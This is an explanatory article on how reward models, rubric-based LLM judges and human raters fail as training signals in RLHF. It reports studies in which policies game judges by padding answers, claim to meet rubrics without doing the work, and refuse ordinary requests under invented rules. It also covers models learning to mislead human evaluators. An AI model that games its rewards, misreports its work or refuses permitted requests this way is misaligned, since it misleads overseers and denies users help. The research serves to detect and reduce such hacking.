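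They could remove some of these biases without retraining. A reward model represents each text as a long list of numbers. The researchers calculated the average difference between the lists for padded and concise answers, then subtracted that component from every text's list before scoring it. This reduced the biases related to length, hedging and an answer's position in a list. But the method could not reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other harm.

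These corrections barely affected benchmark accuracy, which averaged 70.1 per cent before and between 69.3 and 70.1 per cent after. A benchmark score can therefore be almost the same with a bias as without it.

### A perfectly accurate reward model that teaches slowly

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Suppose a reward model ranks four of the policy's answers perfectly, with scores of 0.501, 0.500, 0.499 and 0.498. The policy-gradient update depends on the difference between each score and the average. Here that difference is at most 0.0015, so the policy hardly changes. Another reward model gives the same answers 1.2, 0.4, −0.9 and −0.3. It puts the last two in the wrong order, but its largest difference from the average is 1.1, more than 700 times as large.

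Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this separation by the reward variance, taken over texts that the policy itself produces for a prompt:

Var = average of ( r(x,y) − average reward )²

The variance of the reward equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two texts drawn independently from the policy. Multiplying every score by 10 would multiply the variance by 100, so the researchers put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them. A reward model can still have low variance on that scale if it gives nearly the same score to the texts the policy usually writes, even if it separates texts the policy rarely writes.

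Their main theorem gives a minimum time for reinforcement learning to raise the average reward by a chosen amount. This minimum time is proportional to 1/Var^(1/3), so it becomes 10 times longer when the variance is 1,000 times smaller. The result applies to both the true reward and the proxy, however accurate the reward model is. Low variance makes the gradient small, and the proof shows that the gradient also can't grow quickly during training.

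A second theorem shows that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that improves the text arbitrarily slowly, and an almost completely inaccurate one that improves it quickly. The inaccurate one misranks nearly every text but gives a very high score to a single good one, which the policy soon learns to write. A third theorem shows that the better of two reward models can depend on the starting policy, because a text that one policy often writes may be very rare for another. The last two theorems assume a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible text, and all three assume exact gradients, which real training only estimates.

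In their experiments, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, to follow instructions. They took prompts and answers from the public dataset UltraFeedback, using 80 per cent of the prompts to train reward models and the rest for reinforcement learning. Another reward model, ArmoRM, supplied all the preference labels and served as the true reward.

They trained five reward models with different proportions of on-policy pairs. They made a sixth by squeezing the true reward's scores closer together without changing their order, so it was perfectly accurate but had low variance. They also trained a policy directly on the true reward. The table omits two of the intermediate mixtures.

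| Reward used for training | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on 0% on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the learned models worked better than training on the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with on-policy accuracy and −0.51 with off-policy accuracy. Its strongest correlation, 0.94, was with an average of variance and accuracy.

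The negative correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of them built to be accurate and slow, and the researchers say the relationship can differ for other sets. The correlations therefore don't show that accuracy does harm. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes fell. In another test, with publicly available reward models, the model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score but not in the true reward, because it was inaccurate.

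A squeezed reward slows training but doesn't reinforce bad habits. A model like the one trained without on-policy pairs is more worrying. It had the highest off-policy accuracy of the five learned models, so a benchmark of other models' texts would have ranked it first, but it had the lowest on-policy accuracy. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this pattern trained models poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. The true reward was itself a model, so the experiment can't show whether people would have liked the resulting texts.

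### Do benchmark scores predict the trained policy?

By 2024, RewardBench, the first benchmark for reward models, was becoming less useful for evaluating the newest ones. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies when used for training.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing gives 25 per cent. To test whether the scores were useful, the researchers had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers from the same language model on seven tasks. The benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. Most of these tasks, such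 as mathematics and programming, have answers that can be checked, so the figure is weaker evidence about prose.

The benchmark was much less informative for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Training with a reward model that scored 72.9 on the benchmark raised this average only to 54.5, while training with one that scored 49.8 raised it to 60.2.

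Across all 17 runs, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.7 between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the policy it produced. That result depends on three very poor reward models, which the researchers deliberately trained on reversed preferences. Without those three, the correlation is about −0.7. The benchmark can therefore identify a terrible reward model, but among the decent ones in this study, higher scorers tended to produce worse policies.

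The researchers trace the negative relationship to mismatches. Five of the reward models, including the three with the highest scores, either came from a different family of language models than the policy or were trained on different prompts. The nine decent reward models without a mismatch had benchmark scores ranging from 49.8 to 68.7, yet the policies they produced all averaged between 59.5 and 60.7. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training. They advise developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model rather than use the model itself.

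Razin and colleagues' theory helps explain why best-of-n was easier to predict. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the candidates, while reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between scores and on texts that appear only after the policy has changed.

Other benchmarks are also weak predictors of how reward models rank in use. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can judge answers for individual users. Its ranking of reward models had a correlation of 0.26 with their ranking under best-of-n and 0.37 with that under reinforcement learning. The correlations for two older benchmarks of the same kind were between 0.03 and 0.14.

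Checking why a reward model prefers an answer may help. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models that write an explanation before choosing between two answers. In one example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. The reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic reply to the clinical one, but the reason it gives is that the sympathetic reply has bullet points. A policy could therefore earn the same verdict by using bullet points without expressing any sympathy.

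Lai and colleagues trained the same policy twice, once with each of two reward models whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving while the other's performance collapsed. The reward model behind the collapse had given unsound reasons for 37 to 62 per cent of its correct verdicts on the three benchmarks, compared with 20 to 40 per cent for the other.

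Across all the policies, plain accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with policy quality, while a stricter score that also required sound reasons reached 0.92 to 0.96. Much of this difference comes from the collapsed run. For the six other policies, the published results give correlations of about 0.65 to 0.8 for plain accuracy and 0.8 to 0.9 for the stricter score. Another language model wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the explanations matched them, so its errors could also affect the results.

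### When longer text really is better

Long or well-formatted text is sometimes better. A medical answer may need another sentence to mention a dangerous interaction, and a list can make instructions easier to follow. Stiennon and colleagues note that the best length for a summary depends on how one weighs conciseness against coverage. So a reward that rises with length isn't necessarily wrong, and a policy that writes more may have improved.

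Statistical controls try to separate the effect of length from everything else. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) does this for a popular test in which a language model compares a system's answers with those of a baseline. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, the method fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the system and the difference in length. In simplified form:

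log-odds of a win = advantage of the system + b × (difference in length)

The controlled win rate is the win rate the formula predicts when both responses are equally long. Suppose a system wins 65 per cent of comparisons, which is log-odds of 0.62, and its greater length contributes 0.40 of this. The remaining 0.22 corresponds to a win rate of 55 per cent. Controlling for length raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, from 0.93 to 0.98. Style controls add terms for features such as headings, lists and bold type.

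An advantage that survives the control for length probably reflects an improvement in something else. If the advantage disappears, the reason is unclear, because the regression can't distinguish useful detail from padding. The controlled score can also still be manipulated. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's controlled win rate varied between 23 and 29 per cent just from asking it for answers of different lengths.

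Experiments that change length while holding quality fixed give clearer evidence. Fein and colleagues padded a correct answer, which stayed correct, so any change in the reward model's choice was an effect of the padding. Stiennon and colleagues went further, using edits that were meant to make the text better as well as shorter. Such tests are harder to build for open-ended writing, because researchers can't hold its quality fixed as easily as the correctness of a sum.

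Style controls can also reveal differences between reward models that benchmark scores miss. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained a policy against reward models of different sizes. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the reward tended to rise because the outputs grew longer, but output length was much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. The largest reward model also gave the best results on the style-controlled version of ArenaHard, a chat test, although a higher RewardBench score did not reliably predict a better ArenaHard result.

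Developers may try to solve the problem by subtracting a length penalty from the reward during training. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Reward Bias Substitution* with a 3-billion-parameter chat model and the reward model that led RewardBench 2. They subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8.

The length penalty shortened the answers as intended. But the policy also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, though its score on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the change. A plausible reason is that dropping a qualification shortens the answer and so reduces the penalty, and the reward models in Fein and colleagues' tests already preferred answers without qualifications.

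Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of texts can show whether such a correction has removed a bias, shifted it to another feature or made the policy worse. This holds even if the tester knows the true quality of every text in the set, because the outcome depends on texts that only the trained policy will produce. They recommend testing a correction on at least two policies, using best-of-n or full training, and reporting changes in length, confidence and agreement with the user alongside correctness. They surveyed 30 published methods and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias.

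## Language-model judges and rubrics as rewards and as tests

A reward model gives a score without showing what it is based on. A rubric makes the basis visible by listing what a good answer to a particular prompt should contain, and an LLM judge checks the answer against each item. Developers use rubrics to train models on open-ended questions in fields such as medicine and science.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

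Each criterion in a rubric has a weight, and the judge decides whether the answer meets it, yes or no. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the verdicts as a weighted average:

R = [ Σ₊ w·g + Σ₋ |w|·(1 − g) ] / Σ |w|

Here w is a criterion's weight, and g is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. The sum Σ₊ covers criteria with positive weights, which describe things the answer should do. The sum Σ₋ covers criteria with negative weights, which describe faults, so the answer earns credit by avoiding them. The reward R lies between 0 and 1.

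*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists some real criteria for grading answers to the question "How does the pH of water depend on temperature?" An answer gets 10 points for stating that the pH of pure water changes with temperature and isn't always 7, 9 for mentioning that water absorbs heat when it splits into ions, and 4 for noting that a pH value should come with the temperature of the measurement. If these were the whole rubric, an answer that met only the first and third criteria would score 14/23, or 0.61.

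Suppose this answer also says that heating splits more water molecules into ions. That implies that the splitting absorbs heat, but the answer doesn't state this. A lenient judge might misapply the rubric by crediting the 9-point criterion anyway, raising the score to 1.

Another answer might make all three statements and then wrongly conclude that hot pure water is acidic. Its pH falls below 7, but the water stays neutral. The rubric has no criterion that covers this mistake, so even a perfect judge would give the answer a score of 1.

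### When the judge misapplies the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured the two failures separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. In each field, a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the reward in one run, and a stronger, more expensive judge, GPT-OSS-120B, supplied it in another. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then applied the same rubrics to the same answers.

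On answers from the untrained model, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1 per cent of verdicts in both medicine and science. The weak judge agreed on 82.9 per cent in medicine and 75.8 per cent in science, and it mostly erred by giving credit where the panel gave none.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated

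exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all new credits)

With the weak judge, this rate rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science, with no upward trend. When the researchers repeated the medical run with the weak judge and larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again began near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points.

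The exploitation rate alone can't show that the later training did harm, because it is a share of new credits and could rise simply because real improvements had become rarer. But other scores do show harm. When the policy was trained with the weak judge, the panel's average score for its medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising. On HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by physicians, the same policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277. Both final scores are well above the starting ones, so training with even a weak judge led the policy to meet more of the rubrics' criteria.

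Language models described and sorted all 53,447 criteria that the judges had wrongly credited. In 36 per cent of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35 per cent, the answer only implied what it should have stated, as in the water example. In the other 29 per cent, the judge accepted a related but different claim, or anything on the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. A policy can therefore gain a lot of false credit just by writing vaguely about the right subjects.

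Consulting three large models about every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a check that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric into the policy's own prompt, sampled ten answers to each question, and calculated how probable these answers were with and without the rubric in the prompt. The self-internalisation gap is the average difference per token:

gap = average of [ log π(token | prompt) − log π(token | prompt and rubric) ]

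If a typical token in these answers has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap is log(0.4/0.5), or −0.22. A gap near zero means that the policy already tends to write the same kind of answer without the rubric as with it. The negative of the gap estimates the KL divergence per token between the policy with the rubric and the policy without it.

Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped closing midway through training, within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked. The training judge's score kept rising almost to the end, so it gave no reason to stop training.

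The gap only measures how closely the policy follows the rubric, so it can't show what the rubric omits. Under the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, even though the panel's models preferred the original model's answers when they graded without a rubric.

### When the rubric leaves something out

For this comparison, the three panel models graded answers to 500 medical prompts from the original model and from the model trained with the strong judge. With the rubrics, they preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Without them, they preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent. They also rated each answer from 1 to 7 without using the rubric:

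| | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The trained model's answers averaged 5,778 characters, up from 2,086. The rubrics' weighting may explain the increase. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, while criteria that reward the absence of errors or other faults carried only 8.6 per cent. Training raised the share of presence criteria that the answers met from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, but the share of absence criteria they met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent.

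It is easy to list the facts an answer should contain but much harder to list every way it could go wrong. If a rubric only awards points for what an answer includes, an extra paragraph can raise the score but can't lower it. ROUGE's F1 score, by contrast, falls slightly with every added word that doesn't match the reference.

The most striking rise was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider. The answers went from meeting 25.6 per cent of the criteria for these disclaimers to meeting 60.4 per cent, but the graders rated their safety slightly lower. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists this as an example of rubric exploitation, because an answer can meet the criterion with a stock disclaimer without properly considering the patient's risk.

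The grading without rubrics wasn't neutral either. Graders were told to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a short, fully accurate answer. Because the correctness scale depends on the number of false claims rather than their share, an answer with three times as many claims and the same error rate scores lower. In a separate analysis, as the policy met more presence criteria for a given prompt, its answers tended to contain more false claims, but not a higher proportion of them. The lower correctness rating may therefore reflect longer answers more than a higher error rate, though a patient would still read more false statements.

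Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain with a more balanced rubric, so they have not shown that the rubric's imbalance caused the decline in quality that accompanied it. They also ran each setting only once, though quality declined in all four runs and declined less with the strong judge. In medicine, overall quality fell by about 2.3 points with the weak judge and about 1 point with the strong one. In science, it fell by about 1.65 and 0.3 points.

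### Random errors and errors that a policy can trigger

Both training judges made mistakes, but exploitation grew only with the weak one. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of flawed judges and other automatic checkers and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs.

Suppose a judge gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. It wrongly credits bad answers with probability a and wrongly rejects good ones with probability b, whatever the answers contain. A good answer then earns 1 − b on average and a bad one earns a, so the difference between them is

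J = 1 − a − b

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, J is 0.7, so the policy learns in the right direction but from a signal 70 per cent as strong. In one experiment from the survey, researchers reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of the mathematics questions used in training. The model still reached 72.0 per cent on a benchmark, compared with 75.9 per cent when all the rewards were right. Another model, however, collapsed when only 30 per cent of rewards were wrong.

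An error does far more damage if the policy can trigger it at will. In another experiment, the checker for a set of arithmetic problems accepted any answer containing the word "python". The trained model's accuracy was 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent for a model trained with a sound checker. When the trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not learn to use it, because using it earned too little reward compared with trying to solve the problems.

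LLM judges make errors of this kind too. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that tended to approve answers with a stock opening phrase that seemed to introduce an explanation. After the policy was trained on that judge's verdicts, 94 per cent of its outputs were phrases of this sort.

Real judges have many biases at once, and nobody knows the true quality of the answers they score. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted one known bias at a time. One judge scored each answer against its rubric, and another checked the answer for a particular feature. The policy, a model with 4 billion parameters, received

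reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, 0 if not)

The features were particular words, a tone of good wishes, self-praise and a rigid layout. The researchers tried each one on two sets of prompts, one on following instructions and one on health. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bias, and its reward kept rising while the rubric score stalled or fell. For example, ordinary rubric training raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

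Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478, and sooner when good answers already tended to contain the feature early in training. The warm tone was about equally common in successful and unsuccessful health answers, and the policy began to exploit it at step 68. The odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, and the policy took more than 450 steps to begin exploiting it in both sets of prompts. The researchers suspect that the feature was so rare in the two runs without exploitation that the policy never discovered the bonus.

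They also built an auditing agent, a language model with tools for searching and analysing training logs. It could see the prompts, rubrics, answers and total reward, but not the separate rubric score. It found the exploitation in all six runs by comparing early answers with late ones, and its estimates of when the exploitation began were off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that looked at sampled steps in isolation missed three of the six. All six runs contained exploitation, so this test didn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

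### Credit for claiming to comply

Self-praise also appears when nobody has deliberately rewarded it. *OPD Before RL* first trained a model to imitate answers from a larger teacher model that could see the rubrics, then used reinforcement learning, with the language model Qwen3-32B judging each answer against its rubric. After 600 steps on science questions, a keyword search flagged 75.2 per cent of the answers for mentioning the rubric or describing themselves as correct, complete or well organised.

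One question required a derivation in statistical physics. The model's answer included statements that it gave the full derivation and met the rubric, but it contained no derivation. It still received full marks. An answer from a differently trained model contained actual formulas and scored 0.648.

Wang, Shi and colleagues then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with instructions to ignore bare claims of success and to quote the text that met each criterion. The average score over all the answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The judge could therefore detect many of the omissions, but the original instructions had not required it to check for them. The inflated scores also left the policy with less to learn from. For 41 per cent of prompts, all eight sampled answers had received full marks, so the rubric score did not distinguish between them.

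The policy may have picked up this habit in the imitation stage. The teacher was told to maximise the rubric score, so some of its answers may have included claims of compliance, which reinforcement learning then amplified. When the researchers removed that instruction, the policy learned another shortcut, writing outlines of what an answer should discuss. Regrading lowered its average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

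Using on-policy distillation as the first stage largely avoided the problem. In this method, the model writes its own answers and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token, instead of copying finished answers. After the same reinforcement learning, the search flagged only 1.7 per cent of answers, and regrading lowered the score from 0.894 to 0.889. The judge and the rubrics were the same in both cases, so whether a policy exploits a flaw depends partly on what it learned before reinforcement learning.

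### Judges that reason before they score

A judge that reasons before scoring might be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), at Meta and Yale, tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using a simulated design like that of Gao and colleagues. They trained smaller judges to reproduce the scores, from 0 to 9, that a gold judge, GPT-OSS-120B, gave to answers. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, gave a score straight away. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion, first wrote out their reasons, which they had learned to do from the gold judge's written reasoning. Each judge then supplied the reward for training policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters.

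The policies hacked non-reasoning judges of every size. Most policies eventually received the maximum score from the judge that trained them, while their gold scores fell. With larger judges, gold scores started falling later and usually peaked higher, but they still fell. Adding a KL penalty with the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the decline either, at any of the four strengths tried between 0.001 and 0.1.

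The policies hacked the 14-billion-parameter judge as before, even when it was given rubrics. The gold judge wrote a rubric for each prompt, and the trained judge used it both when learning to score and when training the policy. The rubrics did raise the trained judge's agreement with the gold judge, from 87.8 to 89.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect.

In training with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. Yet the 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold judge less than the large non-reasoning judge did, with an agreement score of only 85.9. As with the reward models in the previous section, agreement on a fixed set of answers did not predict the results of training.

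The researchers then read more than 100 answers from the most successful policy. It consistently refused ordinary requests, invented rules that forbade them, and declared the refusals correct. The gold judge gave these answers high marks. Its instructions already included a warning about text written to manipulate the score, and further changes aimed at this pattern did not help.

Both the training judge's score and the gold score went up, so neither showed this. The smaller judges may have picked up the gold judge's weaknesses from examples of its reasoning. When the researchers trained reasoning judges without those examples, the policies learned to get undeserved high scores from the training judge but did not get high scores from the gold judge.

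GPT-OSS-120B was also the strong training judge in the Scale AI study, where exploitation did not grow. But those runs lasted fewer than 500 steps, and the refusals increased sharply only after at least 700. The prompts, grading instructions and step sizes also differed, so it is unclear whether longer training at Scale AI would have produced a similar increase.

### What reduces exploitation

Even so, rubrics are not necessarily worse than the alternatives. Gupta and Joshi report that a judge using a checklist was less accurate on RewardBench than specialised reward models but trained better policies. This may be because a single trick is less likely to satisfy a dozen separate questions than to raise one overall score. Careful rubric writing also helps. In another study from the survey, policies scored 35.9 on HealthBench when their training rubrics were written with the help of reference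 answers, and 32.0 when they were not.

Developers can also strengthen the judge against known tricks. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers retrained a judge on phrases that had fooled it. The average number of wrongly credited answers in a training run fell from 655 to 42, and the retraining prevented all eight collapses that false credit had caused. But a new search still found phrases that fooled the retrained judges 9 to 31 per cent of the time.

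Another approach is to vary the criteria during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of each rubric from the reward at every training step. It scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. Removing 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria worked best, as measured by a stronger judge on benchmarks outside the training data, and the reward on the training task stayed close to its usual level. This makes it harder for the model to rely on any one criterion, but it can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubric before training, because methods that act during training leave them in place.

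### Benchmarks that rely on judges

The policy that refused ordinary requests also did well on a public benchmark, Arena-Hard-V2, which uses a language model (here GPT-4.1) to compare each system's answers with a baseline model's. On creative writing, the 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6 per cent, between DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2 and OpenAI's o3 at 92.4. On the benchmark's hard prompts, which include programming and mathematics problems, it scored only 39.1. Liu and colleagues trained policies the same way from two other starting models, but these policies did not do as well on the benchmark. The researchers suspect that the starting model made the difference.

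They also trained a policy with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers. It scored 99.2 on creative writing and 97.2 on the hard prompts without the benchmark's style control, and was still near the top with it, at 90.8 and 86.2. In its answers, the policy added invented requirements to the user's request and then met them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own and so marked down the other answer for ignoring them.

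The planted-bias experiments produced a milder case. Training with the self-praise bonus on instruction-following prompts lowered a model's score on IFBench, a test of how well it follows precise instructions, from 31.7 to 23.7. Its score on an earlier version of Arena-Hard, which uses an LLM judge, went from 10.3 to 10.5. Rubric training without the bonus gave 33.3 on IFBench and 8.5 on Arena-Hard. The self-praising model therefore scored slightly higher than the model trained without the bonus on Arena-Hard, but much lower on IFBench. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the hacked style happened to suit Arena-Hard's judge.

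Using several judges, like using several reward models, helps less when they make similar mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges carry about as much information as two independent ones. By a standard formula, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are worth

n / ( 1 + (n − 1)ρ )

independent judges. A correlation of 0.44 reduces nine judges to two, and would reduce a panel of three to 1.6. A unanimous verdict from the Scale AI panel may therefore be weaker evidence than three separate opinions. The difference between grading with and without a rubric is harder to dismiss, because the same three models produced both results.

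Mahmoud and colleagues checked how well individual judges matched medical and science experts, using about 3,200 expert verdicts in each field. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100 on an accuracy measure that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts. The weak training judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, while the strong training judge scored 80.2 and 80.1. The panel members therefore agreed with the experts hardly more than the strong judge they were meant to check. The answers in this test came from versions of GPT-4, so the results can't show how well the panel grades text from a policy that has learned to score well with a judge.

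## When human ratings are themselves a poor guide

Most experiments comparing a score with human ratings have treated the ratings as the truth. But raters usually work quickly and for pay, and they sometimes lack the knowledge or source material needed to spot a mistake. A policy trained on their choices can learn to write text that does well only under those conditions.

### Labellers who preferred copying

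The summarisers that Ziegler and colleagues trained on labellers' choices mostly copied from the source, as the first section described. The labellers had picked the best of four summaries. Their instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy but did not tell them to penalise copying. The figures in the table come from OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the researchers' own account of the project. "New sentences" are those that do not appear in the source. The researchers judged accuracy themselves, on 30 articles or posts from each dataset.

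| | New sentences, news | New sentences, Reddit | Accurate, news | Accurate, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written references | 96.7% | 98.9% | – | – |
| Original language model | 91.7% | 96.3% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Trained on example summaries | 83.6% | 96.9% | 19 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| Trained on labellers' choices | 2.5% | 29.0% | 29 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Trained on examples, then choices | 69.6% | 94.0% | 20 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

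Labellers had good reason to prefer copied sentences. The model trained only on example summaries wrote new ones, but most of its Reddit summaries were inaccurate.

Labellers also preferred summaries copied from the source to the human-written references, even though OpenAI's researchers found the references accurate and better at conveying the overall message. They liked the first three sentences of the source even more. OpenAI attributes this to labellers working quickly and following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it".

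This was harder to notice because the researchers gathered comparisons while the policy was training, with about 30 minutes between generating a text and receiving a label. Quality control was difficult at that speed, and they often discovered a drop in label quality only after a training run had finished.

Labellers chose the same Reddit summary as the researchers only 46 per cent of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another about 60 per cent of the time. Random guessing among four summaries would produce 25 per cent agreement.

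### Teaching labellers what to look for

Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary by their own judgement and tried to get labellers to share it. They compared many summaries themselves before writing the instructions. In paid training, new labellers saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why, and the researchers kept only those who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. The researchers sent out comparisons in large batches, which left time to check the results. They drew 10 to 20 per cent of each labeller's questions from a shared pool so that they could compare labellers. They paid by the hour, which weakened the incentive to rush.

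Before reading a post, each labeller wrote down what the summaries alone seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities they might have missed if they had read the post first.

The resulting agreement rates, 77 per cent with the researchers and 73 per cent among them, are not directly comparable with those from 2019, because these labellers chose between two summaries instead of four and guessing would give 50 per cent. A simple correction measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

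corrected agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

| | Labellers with researchers | Researchers with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 0.54 | 0.46 |

By this measure, the researchers agreed with one another about equally in both projects, so the task had not become much clearer, but the labellers' agreement with the researchers nearly doubled. The comparison is rough because the two projects used different models and texts.

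The 77 per cent figure comes from the comparisons the researchers had labelled most often, which were between summaries by a single model without reinforcement learning. Over the whole training set, the estimate was 73 per cent. It ranged from about 65 per cent, for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons, to about 85 per cent for the most proficient on the easiest. The hardest comparisons, between two summaries from the same reinforcement-learned policy, matter most for improving a policy further.

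When the researchers discussed comparisons with one another, their agreement rose to about 95 per cent. Much of their disagreement therefore came from points one of them had missed rather than lasting differences in taste, although people may also give way to a confident colleague. Taking the most common answer from three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent, but the researchers still usually collected only one label per comparison because they preferred to have more comparisons.

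Labellers can agree closely and still be wrong. If they had always picked the copied summary, they would have agreed almost perfectly. Stiennon and colleagues' method corrects labellers who overlook something the researchers can see, but it can't correct errors the researchers would also miss.

### Higher approval without better answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied tasks that have a correct answer but where errors are hard to see. They hypothesized that a model trained on an imperfect imitation of human approval would become more convincing without becoming more accurate.

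The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. For each question, the researchers kept the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The policy, based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, had to choose an answer and argue for it. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems. A different 7-billion-parameter model wrote a program for each problem, and the program counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests (34 on average).

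They trained policies with three rewards. For the reading task, one reward model was trained on people's verdicts on earlier answers and arguments, and another on users' votes on Chatbot Arena. For programming, there were too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests and 0 if not.

The researchers chose that programming reward after a pilot study in which evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program. The reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between two evaluators. True correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with their verdicts.

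For the main study, the researchers recruited 35 experienced readers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, and 10 students who knew Python well. They had already dismissed candidates who did poorly in training, including some who simply agreed with the model's arguments. The readers had three minutes per question, with the passage on screen, and earned $3 for a right verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

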